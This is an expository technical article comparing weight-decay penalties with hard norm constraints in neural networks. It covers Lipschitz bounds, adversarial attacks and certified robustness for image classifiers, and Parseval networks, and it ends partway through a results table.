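# Hard constraints versus penalties on neural-network weights: effects on generalisation and adversarial robustness

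## Penalties, constraints and the sensitivity of a network

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which are stored in matrices, usually one per layer. Large weights can make the output change a lot when the input barely changes, so most training methods keep the weights small. A penalty adds a term to the training objective that discourages large weights without forbidding them. A constraint sets a limit that the weights must respect, even if the network then fits the training data less well. Keeping the weights small may improve predictions on new data and make the network more resistant to inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

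### What training minimises

Training needs labelled examples and a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the correct labels. An optimiser such as gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. With enough weights, a network can fit chance details of its training examples as well as general patterns. This is called overfitting, and it makes the network perform worse on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data.

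A model can have a small gap between training and test error and still predict poorly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained several small models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units made no errors on its training images and 1.64% on test images. They also trained a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, under three strengths of penalty on the squared weights. The weakest penalty gave 6.7% error on the training images and 7.4% on the test images. The strongest closed the gap but nearly tripled the test error, with 21.2% error in training and 20% on the test.

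Write $E(W)$ for the training loss and $R(W)$ for some measure of the size of the weights. The two problems are then

$$\min_W \; E(W) + \lambda R(W) \qquad \text{(penalty)}$$

$$\min_W \; E(W) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; R(W) \le c \qquad \text{(constraint)}$$

In the penalised problem, $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the loss and the size of the weights, and so determines that size indirectly, whereas $c$ in the constrained problem specifies it directly.

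The most common penalty takes $R$ to be half the sum of the squared weights. Its gradient with respect to each weight is the weight itself, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ becomes

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(\nabla E + \lambda W) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W - \eta \nabla E .$$

Every step shrinks all the weights by the fraction $\eta\lambda$, hence the name weight decay. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces the idea in neural networks to Krogh and Hertz in 1991. The penalty is not equivalent to weight decay under Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, including the part that comes from the penalty. AdamW, which *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) describes as widely adopted, therefore applies the shrinkage separately from the gradient step.

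Weight decay is used routinely, but why it helps is not fully settled. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that complicates the link between small weights and generalisation. Its own experiments show that stronger weight decay also lowers the rank of the weight matrices, the number of independent directions in which they act.

A penalty coefficient is hard to set. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) wanted a network in which half the weights were zero. With a penalty, they needed seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of that target, whereas a constrained method can reach it in one. The example somewhat overstates the advantage of constraining weight norms, because its target was given in advance. The correct norm for a weight matrix is not, so $c$ needs a search as well. Ramirez and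 colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may be the better choice when the quantity is only a regulariser, used to improve the fit to new data. For some losses, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions.

### Three norms of one matrix

The measure $R$ is usually built on a norm, a single number for the size of a matrix, and the common norms disagree. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

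The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here $\sqrt{9+0+16+25}=\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. Weight decay acts on this quantity.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The matrix $W$ turns (1, 1), which has length 1.41, into (3, 9), which has length 9.49. This is a stretch of 6.71, the largest in any direction. $W$ turns (1, −1) into (3, −1), a stretch of only 2.24. These two factors are the singular values of $W$, and the larger, 6.71, is its spectral norm.

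The row-sum norm adds up the absolute values in each row and takes the largest total. The row totals here are 3 and 9, so the norm is 9. This is also a stretch factor if a vector's size is measured by its largest entry (in absolute value) instead of its length. The matrix maps (1, 1), whose largest entry is 1, to (3, 9), whose largest entry is 9.

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values (45 + 5 = 50 for a matrix whose squared singular values are 45 and 5). Limiting it therefore constrains all the singular values together, while a spectral limit applies to each one separately. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) argued that a shared limit has a drawback, because the matrix that stretches some input most under it has only one non-zero singular value and so passes on only one feature. They made this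 argument about fixing the length of each row of a matrix, and said that something similar holds for fixing the Frobenius norm. A study that replaces weight decay with a spectral limit therefore changes both the norm being controlled and the method of control, from a penalty to a hard constraint.

### From layers to the whole network

The Lipschitz constant of a network $F$ is the smallest number $L$ such that

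$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. It is the worst-case sensitivity of the output. Computing it exactly is hard for a large network, but the norms of the layers give a cheap upper bound.

A typical layer computes $Wx+b$ and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For two inputs the offset $b$ cancels, and the difference between the results is $W(x-x')$, whose length is at most the spectral norm of $W$ times the length of $x-x'$. The ReLU cannot widen the difference, because two numbers never move further apart when negative values become zero. Each layer thus multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its own norm, and the next layer starts from the result. For $K$ layers,

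$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\| .$$

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the same formula for the row-sum norm, with distance measured by the largest entry. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the Lipschitz constants of any two functions multiply when one feeds the other and add when their outputs are summed. The bound for a residual block, which adds its input back to its output, is therefore one plus the product of its layers' constants.

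Because the bound is the product of the layers' norms, it can grow quickly with depth. Ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 1,024, while ten layers of norm 1 give a bound of 1. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the norms of the eight main layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, and obtained values from 2.75 to 11, whose product is about 793,000. The network's true Lipschitz constant may be far below this bound. As Szegedy and colleagues noted, a small bound guarantees stability, but a large one does not show that a network is fragile.

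A network's Lipschitz constant, $L$, has a firmer connection with its robustness to altered inputs than with generalisation. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) derives a bound for each. If an adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$, the usual classification loss rises by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$ on average, even in the worst case. The bound on the loss for new data also contains $L$, but another of its terms grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions and, for images, is far larger than the rest. Other theorists have derived generalisation bounds from the product of the layers' spectral norms, though some of them suspect that a small Lipschitz constant alone does not ensure generalisation.

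### Adversarial examples and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every image and every network they tried. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced their small networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. For the penalised linear classifiers, the change needed to fool them rose from 0.062 with the weakest penalty to 0.14 with the strongest, but the smaller weights also made them far less accurate on ordinary images.

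Researchers measure the size of a change to an image mainly in two ways. The $\ell_2$ size is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any one pixel. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ size of 2.8.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny $\ell_\infty$ changes can do so much damage. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon$ times the total of the absolute weights. With 784 weights of average size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it moves by 7.84. For the same limit on each pixel, the sum moves further as images get larger. The row-sum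 norm measures the total of the absolute weights, so it is the natural norm to control against $\ell_\infty$ attacks; the spectral norm is the natural one against $\ell_2$ attacks.

The same reasoning gives a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an undefended network on 89.4% of the altered images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its inventors designed the method for speed, not to find the smallest harmful change. The standard many-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the altered image back whenever the total change exceeds the allowed size.

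The choice of attack can change the verdict on a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on adversarial versions of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then attacked it with changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
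| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, prepared on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

The last row is a transfer attack, in which the attacker cannot access the network's gradients and prepares the images on a substitute network. It barely lowers accuracy. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks trained only against large one-step attacks had no resistance to PGD. A robustness figure from a one-step or transfer attack is therefore weak evidence for any method, constrained or penalised.

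### Measured and proved robustness

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof rules out any successful change up to a stated size. It is a lower bound, because an input may be safe even if the proof does not cover it.

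Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier's robustness can always be certified, but the certified region may be tiny. A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is right, so certified robust accuracy counts only certified inputs that the network labels correctly.

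The certificate that matters most here needs just the Lipschitz constant and the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give a full proof, which runs as follows. Let $M$ be the margin at input $x$, let $y$ be the correct class and $j$ any rival, and let $\delta$ be the change to the input. Write $d = F(x+\delta)-F(x)$ for the resulting change in the scores. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, $\|d\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead of $y$ over $j$ was at least $M$, and it changes by $d_y - d_j$, where

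$$|d_y-d_j| \;\le\; |d_y|+|d_j| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d_y^2+d_j^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|d\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the worst case, in which the correct score falls by exactly as much as the rival score rises. The lead stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

and no change smaller than this can alter the prediction. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, with $L$ measured in the same way, a factor of 2 replaces the $\sqrt{2}$.

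For a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 / 1.414 = 0.354 when $L = 1$ and 0.035 when $L = 10$. On an MNIST image with 256 grey levels, the larger radius covers a shift of about three levels in every pixel. The smaller radius covers a shift of about a third of a level in every pixel, which is too small for the image format to represent because it stores only whole levels.

In practice $L$ is an upper bound, and a loose bound shrinks the certified radius without making the network less robust. In an ordinary small network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of only 0.012, while an attack needed a median change of 0.97. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) implements a sharper variant with machine-checked proofs. This variant bounds the difference between two scores directly, by combining the norms of all layers but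 the last with the length of the difference between two rows of the last matrix.

The formula also shows why small weights alone are not enough. Dividing the last weight matrix and its offsets by ten divides both $L$ and the margin by ten, so the radius does not change. A constraint helps only if training finds large margins within the limit. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with $L = 1$ trained without regard to margins can produce certificates that are correct but close to zero.

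### Ways to enforce a constraint

Projection is the most direct method. The optimiser takes an ordinary step, and if the new weights break the limit, projection moves them back into the allowed set. Suppose the spectral limit is 3 and a step has produced the matrix $W$ above. Multiplying the matrix by 3 / 6.71 gives singular values of 3 and 1. The nearest allowed matrix lowers only the singular value above the limit, leaving 3 and 2.24, but finding it takes a full decomposition of the matrix. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) train with projected steps in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, and *MaxGain* (2018) describes the same approach with a limit that the user sets for each layer. Row-sum norms suit projection because computing one takes a single pass over the entries.

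Another method rewrites the weights so that they satisfy the constraint whatever the optimiser does. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues developed to steady the training of image generators, is the best-known example. The optimiser adjusts a free matrix $V$, and the layer uses

$$\bar W = V / \sigma(V),$$

where $\sigma(V)$ is the spectral norm of $V$. If $V$ is the matrix above, the layer works with singular values of 1 and 0.33. The gradient passes through the division, so each update takes account of the rescaling. Note that the norm becomes exactly one, and not at most one: a matrix of norm 0.5 gets scaled up. This also separates the technique from an earlier penalty on the spectral norm by Yoshida and Miyato, which pushes the norm down without aiming at any particular value.

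Computing the exact spectral norm at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescaling the result each time, so that the vector turns towards the direction the matrix stretches most. Starting from (1, 0), the estimate for $W$ is 5 at first and 6.67 after one more round, while the true value is 6.71. Approaching the true value from below is harmless for stabilising training, but Brau and colleagues point out that it makes certificates overstate robustness, because a certificate divides by $L$.

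The constraint is looser still for convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image. Miyato and colleagues flatten the grid into a matrix and normalise that matrix. But the layer's sensitivity depends on a much larger matrix, which maps the whole image to the whole output, and Gouk and colleagues found very different spectral norms for the two in random trials. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove a bound under which the layer's true norm can be up to 3 times that of the flattened matrix, for a three-by-three grid that moves one pixel at a time. A nominally hard constraint may therefore limit the layer's sensitivity only approximately.

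The remaining method keeps the form of a penalty but adjusts its coefficient during training. This coefficient, the multiplier, usually starts at zero. After each step the algorithm applies

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta_{\text{dual}}\,(R(W)-c)\bigr),$$

where $\eta_{\text{dual}}$ is a step size. If the norm is 1.5, the limit 1 and the step size 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.05, and it goes on rising until the norm comes down. When the weights are comfortably inside the limit, it falls. Setting the step size to zero gives back the ordinary penalty. The weights can break the limit along the way, so this is the weakest of the methods as a guarantee, but it works for any differentiable quantity, including those with no cheap projection. In a small classification task with a required average probability of 70%, Ramirez and colleagues hit the target with step sizes spanning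 orders of magnitude, while no fixed coefficient on the same grid of values did.

A method that hits its target does not necessarily predict well, and prediction is harder to test fairly. The penalty and the constraint must act on the same norm and use the same optimiser, and $\lambda$ and $c$ must be tuned with equal effort. Normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard spread, can make even this comparison unfair. They cancel any change in the overall scale of the weights before them, so weight decay on those weights acts only by changing the effective learning rate, as Gouk and colleagues note from earlier work. Under these conditions, the question for each case is whether a constraint does better than a well-tuned penalty on the same quantity.

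## When a penalty and a constraint give the same result

For convex problems, a constraint cannot do better than a well-tuned penalty on the same quantity, because the two have the same solutions. A function is convex if a straight line joining two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where such a function has zero slope is a global minimum. The loss of a linear model is usually convex in the weights, but the loss of a deep network is not.

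Take a model with a single weight and the loss $(w-3)^2$, which is lowest at $w=3$. Under the limit $|w| \le 1$ the best allowed value is $w=1$, since the loss falls all the way from 0 to 3. With the penalty $\lambda w^2$ instead, training minimises $(w-3)^2+\lambda w^2$. The slope of this sum, $2(w-3)+2\lambda w$, is zero at

$$w=\frac{3}{1+\lambda},$$

which equals 1 when $\lambda = 2$. Other limits have their own matching coefficients:

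| Limit on the size of $w$ | Solution | Matching $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

The limit of 4 has no effect because the loss is already lowest at a point inside it, so it gives the same result as a penalty of zero. No finite penalty gives the same result as a limit of exactly zero, because $3/(1+\lambda)$ approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it.

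### The Lagrangian argument

The general argument combines the loss and the constraint in one function, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(W,\lambda) = E(W) + \lambda\,\bigl(R(W)-c\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $-\lambda c$ does not depend on the weights, so minimising the Lagrangian over $W$ is the same as minimising the penalised loss.

Suppose first that $W^*$ minimises the penalised loss, and set the limit to the size it happens to have, $c = R(W^*)$. Then for any weights $W$ within that limit,

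$$E(W^*) \;\le\; E(W) + \lambda\,\bigl(R(W)-R(W^*)\bigr) \;\le\; E(W).$$

So $W^*$ also solves the constrained problem. Everett proved this step in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). Brooks and Geoffrion point out in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (1966) that it holds for arbitrary functions on arbitrary sets, so it does not need convexity.

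The other direction does need convexity. Suppose $W^*$ solves the constrained problem and lies on the limit. No small move can lower both $E$ and $R$, or $W^*$ would not be the best allowed choice. So the two gradients point in opposite directions, and $\nabla E(W^*) = -\lambda \nabla R(W^*)$ for some $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, the slopes at $w=1$ are −4 for the loss and 2 for $w^2$, which gives $\lambda = 2$ again. The penalised loss therefore has zero slope at $W^*$. If $E$ and $R$ are convex, the penalised loss is too, and $W^*$ minimises it.

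*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves that the penalty and the constraint are equivalent for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. *An Equivalence between the Lasso and Support Vector Machines* (2013) adds that a weaker penalty always corresponds to a looser limit. Lowering the penalty strength $\lambda$ therefore produces the same models, in the same order, as raising the limit $c$.

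With several weights, the matching limit shrinks some more than others. Princeton University's *DL lecture3 regularization I* shows that near a minimum, a squared penalty shrinks the weights most in the directions where the loss is flattest. For the loss $\tfrac12\left[9(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2\right]$ and the penalty $\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, the solution is (0.9, 0.5). Limiting the length of the weight vector to 1.03, the length of that solution, gives the same point. Training without a limit gives (1, 1), and scaling that down to the same length gives (0.73, 0.73), where the loss is more than twice as high as at (0.9, 0.5).

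When each weight has its own limit, a penalty needs a separate coefficient for each weight to give the same result. For the loss $(w_1-3)^2+(w_2-2)^2$ with both weights limited to 1, the matching coefficients on the squared weights are 2 and 1. A single coefficient of 2 would give weights of 1 and 0.67. Similarly, one weight-decay coefficient for a whole network corresponds to one limit on the total squared norm, not to a separate limit for each layer. An experiment that replaces the coefficient with layer-by-layer limits therefore changes both how the permitted norm is divided among layers and how strictly training enforces it.

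Theorists still have a reason to prefer the constraint. Page and Grünewälder (2019), in *Ivanov-Regularised Least-Squares Estimators over Large RKHSs and Their Interpolation Spaces*, studied a flexible form of regression that limits the norm of the fitted function. The limit confines the function to a set of known size, which helps to bound its error on new data, whereas a penalty gives no direct control over the norm. They can still compute the constrained solution by solving the penalised problem repeatedly and adjusting the coefficient until the norm matches the limit. With that coefficient, both problems give the same function and therefore the same predictions.

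### Where the match fails

Now let the loss be $1-w^2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. It falls as $w$ grows, and falls faster the larger $w$ gets. Under the limit $w \le 0.5$ the solution is $w=0.5$, with a loss of 0.75. With the penalty $\lambda w$, training minimises

$$1-w^2+\lambda w .$$

The graph of this function bends downwards, so its minimum is always at one end of the interval. The function equals 1 at $w=0$ and $\lambda$ at $w=1$. Minimising it therefore gives $w=1$ if $\lambda<1$ and $w=0$ if $\lambda>1$, with a tie at $\lambda=1$. No value of $\lambda$ gives $w=0.5$. The Lagrange multiplier at $w=0.5$ exists and equals 1, but setting $\lambda=1$ makes $w=0.5$ the maximum of the penalised loss.

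Only the loss is non-convex in this example. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, a reply to Everett, had already shown that the method can fail in such simple cases.

You can see the difference by plotting the lowest achievable loss at each limit $c$. In the first example, this curve is $(3-c)^2$, which bends upwards, and a penalty of $\lambda|w|$ selects the point where the slope is $-\lambda$. In the second, the curve is $1-c^2$, which bends downwards, so a penalty can find only its two ends. How much this matters in practice depends on how far the curve is from convex. Brooks and Geoffrion note that a penalty may still come close enough to the desired limit to give a useful approximate solution.

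Ramirez and colleagues use an example of the same type, minimising $\cos x$ subject to a limit on $\sin x$, and adjust the multiplier during training instead of fixing it. The plain update does not converge here, and $x$ either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an end of the interval. They had to damp the update, which is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on violations of the constraint. With damping, the method found the correct solution at every level they tried.

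In the example with $1-w^2$, adding the squared term $2(w-0.5)^2$ to the penalised loss with $\lambda=1$ gives $w^2-w+1.5$, which is lowest at 0.5. A penalty on the excess alone, $\lambda\max(0,\,w-0.5)$, also selects 0.5 for any $\lambda$ above 1.5. A penalty proportional to the size of the weight therefore fails here, but other added terms can succeed. Both of the successful terms contain the number 0.5, however, so somebody has to choose the limit first.

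The first half of the Lagrangian argument still holds for neural networks. Any local minimum of the penalised problem is also a local solution of the constrained problem under some limit, because the same inequality holds among nearby weights. The reverse may not hold, so a constraint can reach solutions that a fixed penalty cannot, but this does not make those solutions better at prediction. The equivalence also assumes that training reaches the optimum, and in practice it often stops earlier.

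### The case for constraints in deep learning

Ramirez and colleagues argue that deep learning should use constraints wherever a quantity has to meet a definite requirement. They say a fixed penalty may not reach the required level, takes a lot of effort to tune, and allows training to violate the requirement if doing so lowers the loss. They have since revised the paper to include five counterarguments and a guide to choosing a method.

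Their attempt to switch off half of a network's weights is better evidence that penalties need tuning than that they cannot reach certain levels. The seven penalties left between 25.3% and 84.5% of the weights active, and one of them reached the target, leaving 50.5% active. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run.

Missing the target did more harm in their small classification task with a linear model. The constrained method reached 84% accuracy at the required average probability of 70%, while the closest penalty overshot to 75% and reached only 74% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might well find a coefficient that hits the target.

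They concede that for regularisers, where a quantity is only something to discourage or trade off, a hard limit draws a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable values than the problem itself contains. This is the strongest counterargument to constraining weight norms, which are usually quantities of this kind. A layer's spectral norm matters because of its effect on predictions or robustness, and the best value is whichever works best on held-out data. Their general case for constraints therefore gives little reason to expect a norm limit to improve generalisation. Even robustness certificates, which need a known bound on the Lipschitz constant, do not strictly require a limit, since one can compute the bound after penalised training.

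They also consider more practical arguments for penalties. One is that a penalty keeps the ordinary training procedure, though adjusting a multiplier added only 5.2% and 1.6% to the running time in their two experiments. Another is that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. They reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement, but this reply is weak when there is no requirement to meet.

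Ramirez and colleagues also concede that constrained training can be unstable, particularly when each step estimates the constraint from a small batch of data, and that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. These problems mostly disappear for weight norms. A norm depends only on the weights, so it has no sampling noise and is the same on every dataset. Many norm limits can also be enforced by direct projection, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend whenever it takes little computation. Weight norms are thus unusually easy to constrain, even though they rarely have to meet a requirement.

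### Setting a trade-off or setting a level

At the penalised optimum, reducing $R$ by a small amount raises the loss by about $\lambda$ times that amount. With a hard constraint on $R$ instead, the rate at which the loss rises depends on the data.

A limit and a penalty that give the same result can give different results when the training problem changes. If someone doubles the loss in the first example to $2(w-3)^2$, the limit of 1 still gives $w=1$, but the penalty coefficient must double from 2 to 4 to match it. If new data move the lowest point of the original loss from 3 to 6, the limit again gives $w=1$, while the old coefficient of 2 now gives $w=2$. The limit is useful if the larger weight would fit noise, and harmful if it would fit a real pattern in the new data.

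The penalty strength that matches a given limit is hard to calculate in advance. *A Variational View on Statistical Multiscale Estimation* (2021) notes that the correspondence depends on the data and has no explicit formula even in a simple case. A limit is easier to choose when outside knowledge fixes it. The 2021 paper limits the misfit between model and data, and the known noise level indicates how large that misfit should be. Page and Grünewälder give the example of estimating a particle's path when physical conditions restrict its velocity. Such knowledge is seldom available for the norm of a network's weight matrix.

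When the right value isn't known in advance, both the penalty strength and the constraint's limit have to be found by search, so it matters how much a slightly wrong value increases the error. The best evidence comes from the lasso, a linear method that penalises or limits the sum of the absolute weights so that many of them become zero. In *Sensitivity of ℓ1 minimization to parameter choice*, Berk, Plan and Yılmaz (2018) studied how well each version recovers a signal with few non-zero entries from noisy measurements, using the squared error relative to the noise level. In large problems with very little noise, exactly one limit gives a near-optimal result, and with any other limit the relative error grows without bound.

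A tight limit does so badly because it forces an error that more precise measurements can't reduce. For example, if the true signal has a single nonzero entry of 1, the limit is 0.9 and the noise is 0.01, the error is at least 0.1, or ten times the noise. A limit that is too loose lets noise into the many entries that should be zero.

Setting the penalty coefficient too high was less harmful, raising the squared error by at most about the square of the overshoot, but setting it too low could also be disastrous. This result assumes that the noise level is known, because the coefficient is scaled to it. Berk, Plan and Yılmaz extended the comparison to a broader class of random measurements in *On the best choice of LASSO program given data parameters* (2020), and again found the limit more sensitive to poor tuning at low noise. *A Cross Validation Framework for Signal Denoising with Applications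 to Trend Filtering* (2022) makes a similar point about tuning. Doubling the ideal coefficient at most doubles the lasso's expected error, while a search over limits probably needs a much finer grid to do as well.

These findings do not contradict the ease of tuning that Ramirez and colleagues report, because Ramirez and colleagues had targets given in advance, whereas the lasso studies measured the error from choosing the wrong target. Results for sparse linear models may not carry over to norm limits in deep networks, but they rule out the general claim that a limit is easier to tune than a coefficient. A comparison that tries only a few values of each may favour whichever is less sensitive to the exact value chosen.

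## Parseval networks: keeping weight matrices close to orthogonal

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues proposed Parseval networks, image classifiers whose hidden layers are meant never to increase the difference between two inputs. If every hidden layer had a Lipschitz constant of at most one, the bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant would not grow with depth. Cisse and colleagues call this limit a constraint, but they enforce it on the weight matrices only through a weak penalty. Their networks withstood small one-step attacks better than ordinary networks did and were slightly more accurate on unaltered images from two of three datasets. Researchers who later used stronger attacks found much smaller benefits, and sometimes none.

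### Orthonormal rows and weighted averages

The rows of a matrix $W$ are orthonormal if each has length one and any two are at right angles, that is, if $WW^\top = I$. All the singular values of such a matrix are one, so its spectral norm is also one. Mathematicians call these matrices Parseval tight frames, hence the name of the method. Rows of length one alone do not guarantee a spectral norm of one. For example, a matrix whose two rows are both (1, 0) has a spectral norm of about 1.41.

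The Lipschitz bound only requires the largest singular value to be at most one, but orthonormal rows make every singular value equal to one. Cisse and colleagues chose this stricter condition because they considered it impractical to compute the largest singular value at every training step. Their method therefore raises small singular values as well as lowering large ones, and either change could affect the results.

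Convolutional layers need a correction because they use each input value several times. In one dimension, a filter that covers $2k+1$ neighbouring values uses each value up to $2k+1$ times, so Cisse and colleagues divide the layer's output by $\sqrt{2k+1}$.

The sum in an ordinary residual block can have a Lipschitz constant of two even if the block's layers have a constant of one. A Parseval network replaces the sum with a weighted average, $\alpha_1 x + \alpha_2 f(x)$, whose coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one, so the block's constant stays at or below one. Training adjusts the coefficients, and after each step an exact projection restores these two conditions. For example, coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.7 and 0.3.

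Parseval networks thus put a hard constraint on the averaging coefficients and ordinary weight decay on the last layer. For the hidden weight matrices, which matter most here, they use a method between a hard constraint and a penalty.

### One small step on a penalty

After each ordinary training step, Cisse and colleagues update every hidden weight matrix by

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)\,W - \beta\, W W^\top W .$$

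They call this a projection, but it is one gradient step on a penalty. Take

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{4}\,\|WW^\top - I\|_F^2 ,$$

where $F$ marks the Frobenius norm. This is zero when the rows are orthonormal, and its gradient is $\beta\,(WW^\top - I)\,W$. Subtracting that gradient from $W$ gives the update above. (Cisse and colleagues put $\beta/2$ in front of the penalty, which strictly doubles the gradient, but this only changes the scale of $\beta$.)

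The update leaves the directions in which the matrix acts unchanged and moves each singular value $s$ separately:

$$s \leftarrow s + \beta s\,(1-s^2).$$

Singular values above one fall and those between zero and one rise. In the CIFAR experiments $\beta$ was 0.0003, so one update reduces a singular value of 1.5 to 1.4994. A true projection would set it to 1 in one step.

If nothing else changed the matrix, about 5,600 of these small updates would bring a singular value of 1.5 down to 1.01. That is around 14 of the 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. But an ordinary training step comes between every two updates and may push the value up again. The value settles where the two effects balance, as it would under any penalty.

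That balance shifts during training because Cisse and colleagues cut the learning rate in three stages, from 0.1 to 0.0008, but kept $\beta$ fixed. The penalty therefore became 125 times stronger relative to the loss, so the method starts as a weak penalty and ends closer to a constraint.

For large fully connected layers, they also saved time by updating only a random 30% of the rows at each step. Even so, the singular values they measured in such a network were tightly concentrated around one, whereas weight decay left many near zero. The penalty came close to its target in practice, but it does not guarantee a limit on the spectral norm. Small excesses multiply with depth, so 28 plain layers with a norm of 1.1 have a combined bound of about 14. Luo and colleagues write in their 2026 review that minimising the penalty ensures a spectral norm of at most one, but that claim is too strong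 for a method that takes one small step at a time.

### The original experiments

The main experiments used wide residual networks, which have more channels per layer and fewer layers than standard residual networks. Cisse and colleagues trained 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They trained 16-layer networks on SVHN, a collection of digits cut from street-level photographs of house numbers.

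The strong baseline combined weight decay (coefficient 0.0005), batch normalisation, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Cisse and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that this combination improved both accuracy and robustness. They chose $\beta$ using validation images but describe the weight-decay coefficient only as a default, so the two methods may not have been tuned equally.

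"Parseval Networks: Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples" does not specify whether its Parseval networks kept batch normalisation. If they did not, the comparison changed both the weight constraint and the normalisation. If they did keep it, the layers did not have the intended limit, because batch normalisation divides each channel of a layer's output by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale. For example, if a layer of norm one produces outputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learned scale is one, batch normalisation multiplies them by ten. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that this can cancel the control over the weights.

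Cisse and colleagues measured the attacks by their signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, $20\log_{10}(\|x\|_2/\|\delta\|_2)$, where $x$ is the image and $\delta$ the change. A ratio of 50 dB means that the length of the change is 0.3% of the image's length. The other ratios they used, 45, 40 and 33 dB, correspond to 0.6%, 1% and 2.2%. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of networks trained without adversarial examples:

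| Dataset | Network | No attack | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| | Orthogonality only | 95.82 | 91.85 | 88.56 | 78.79 | 61.38 |
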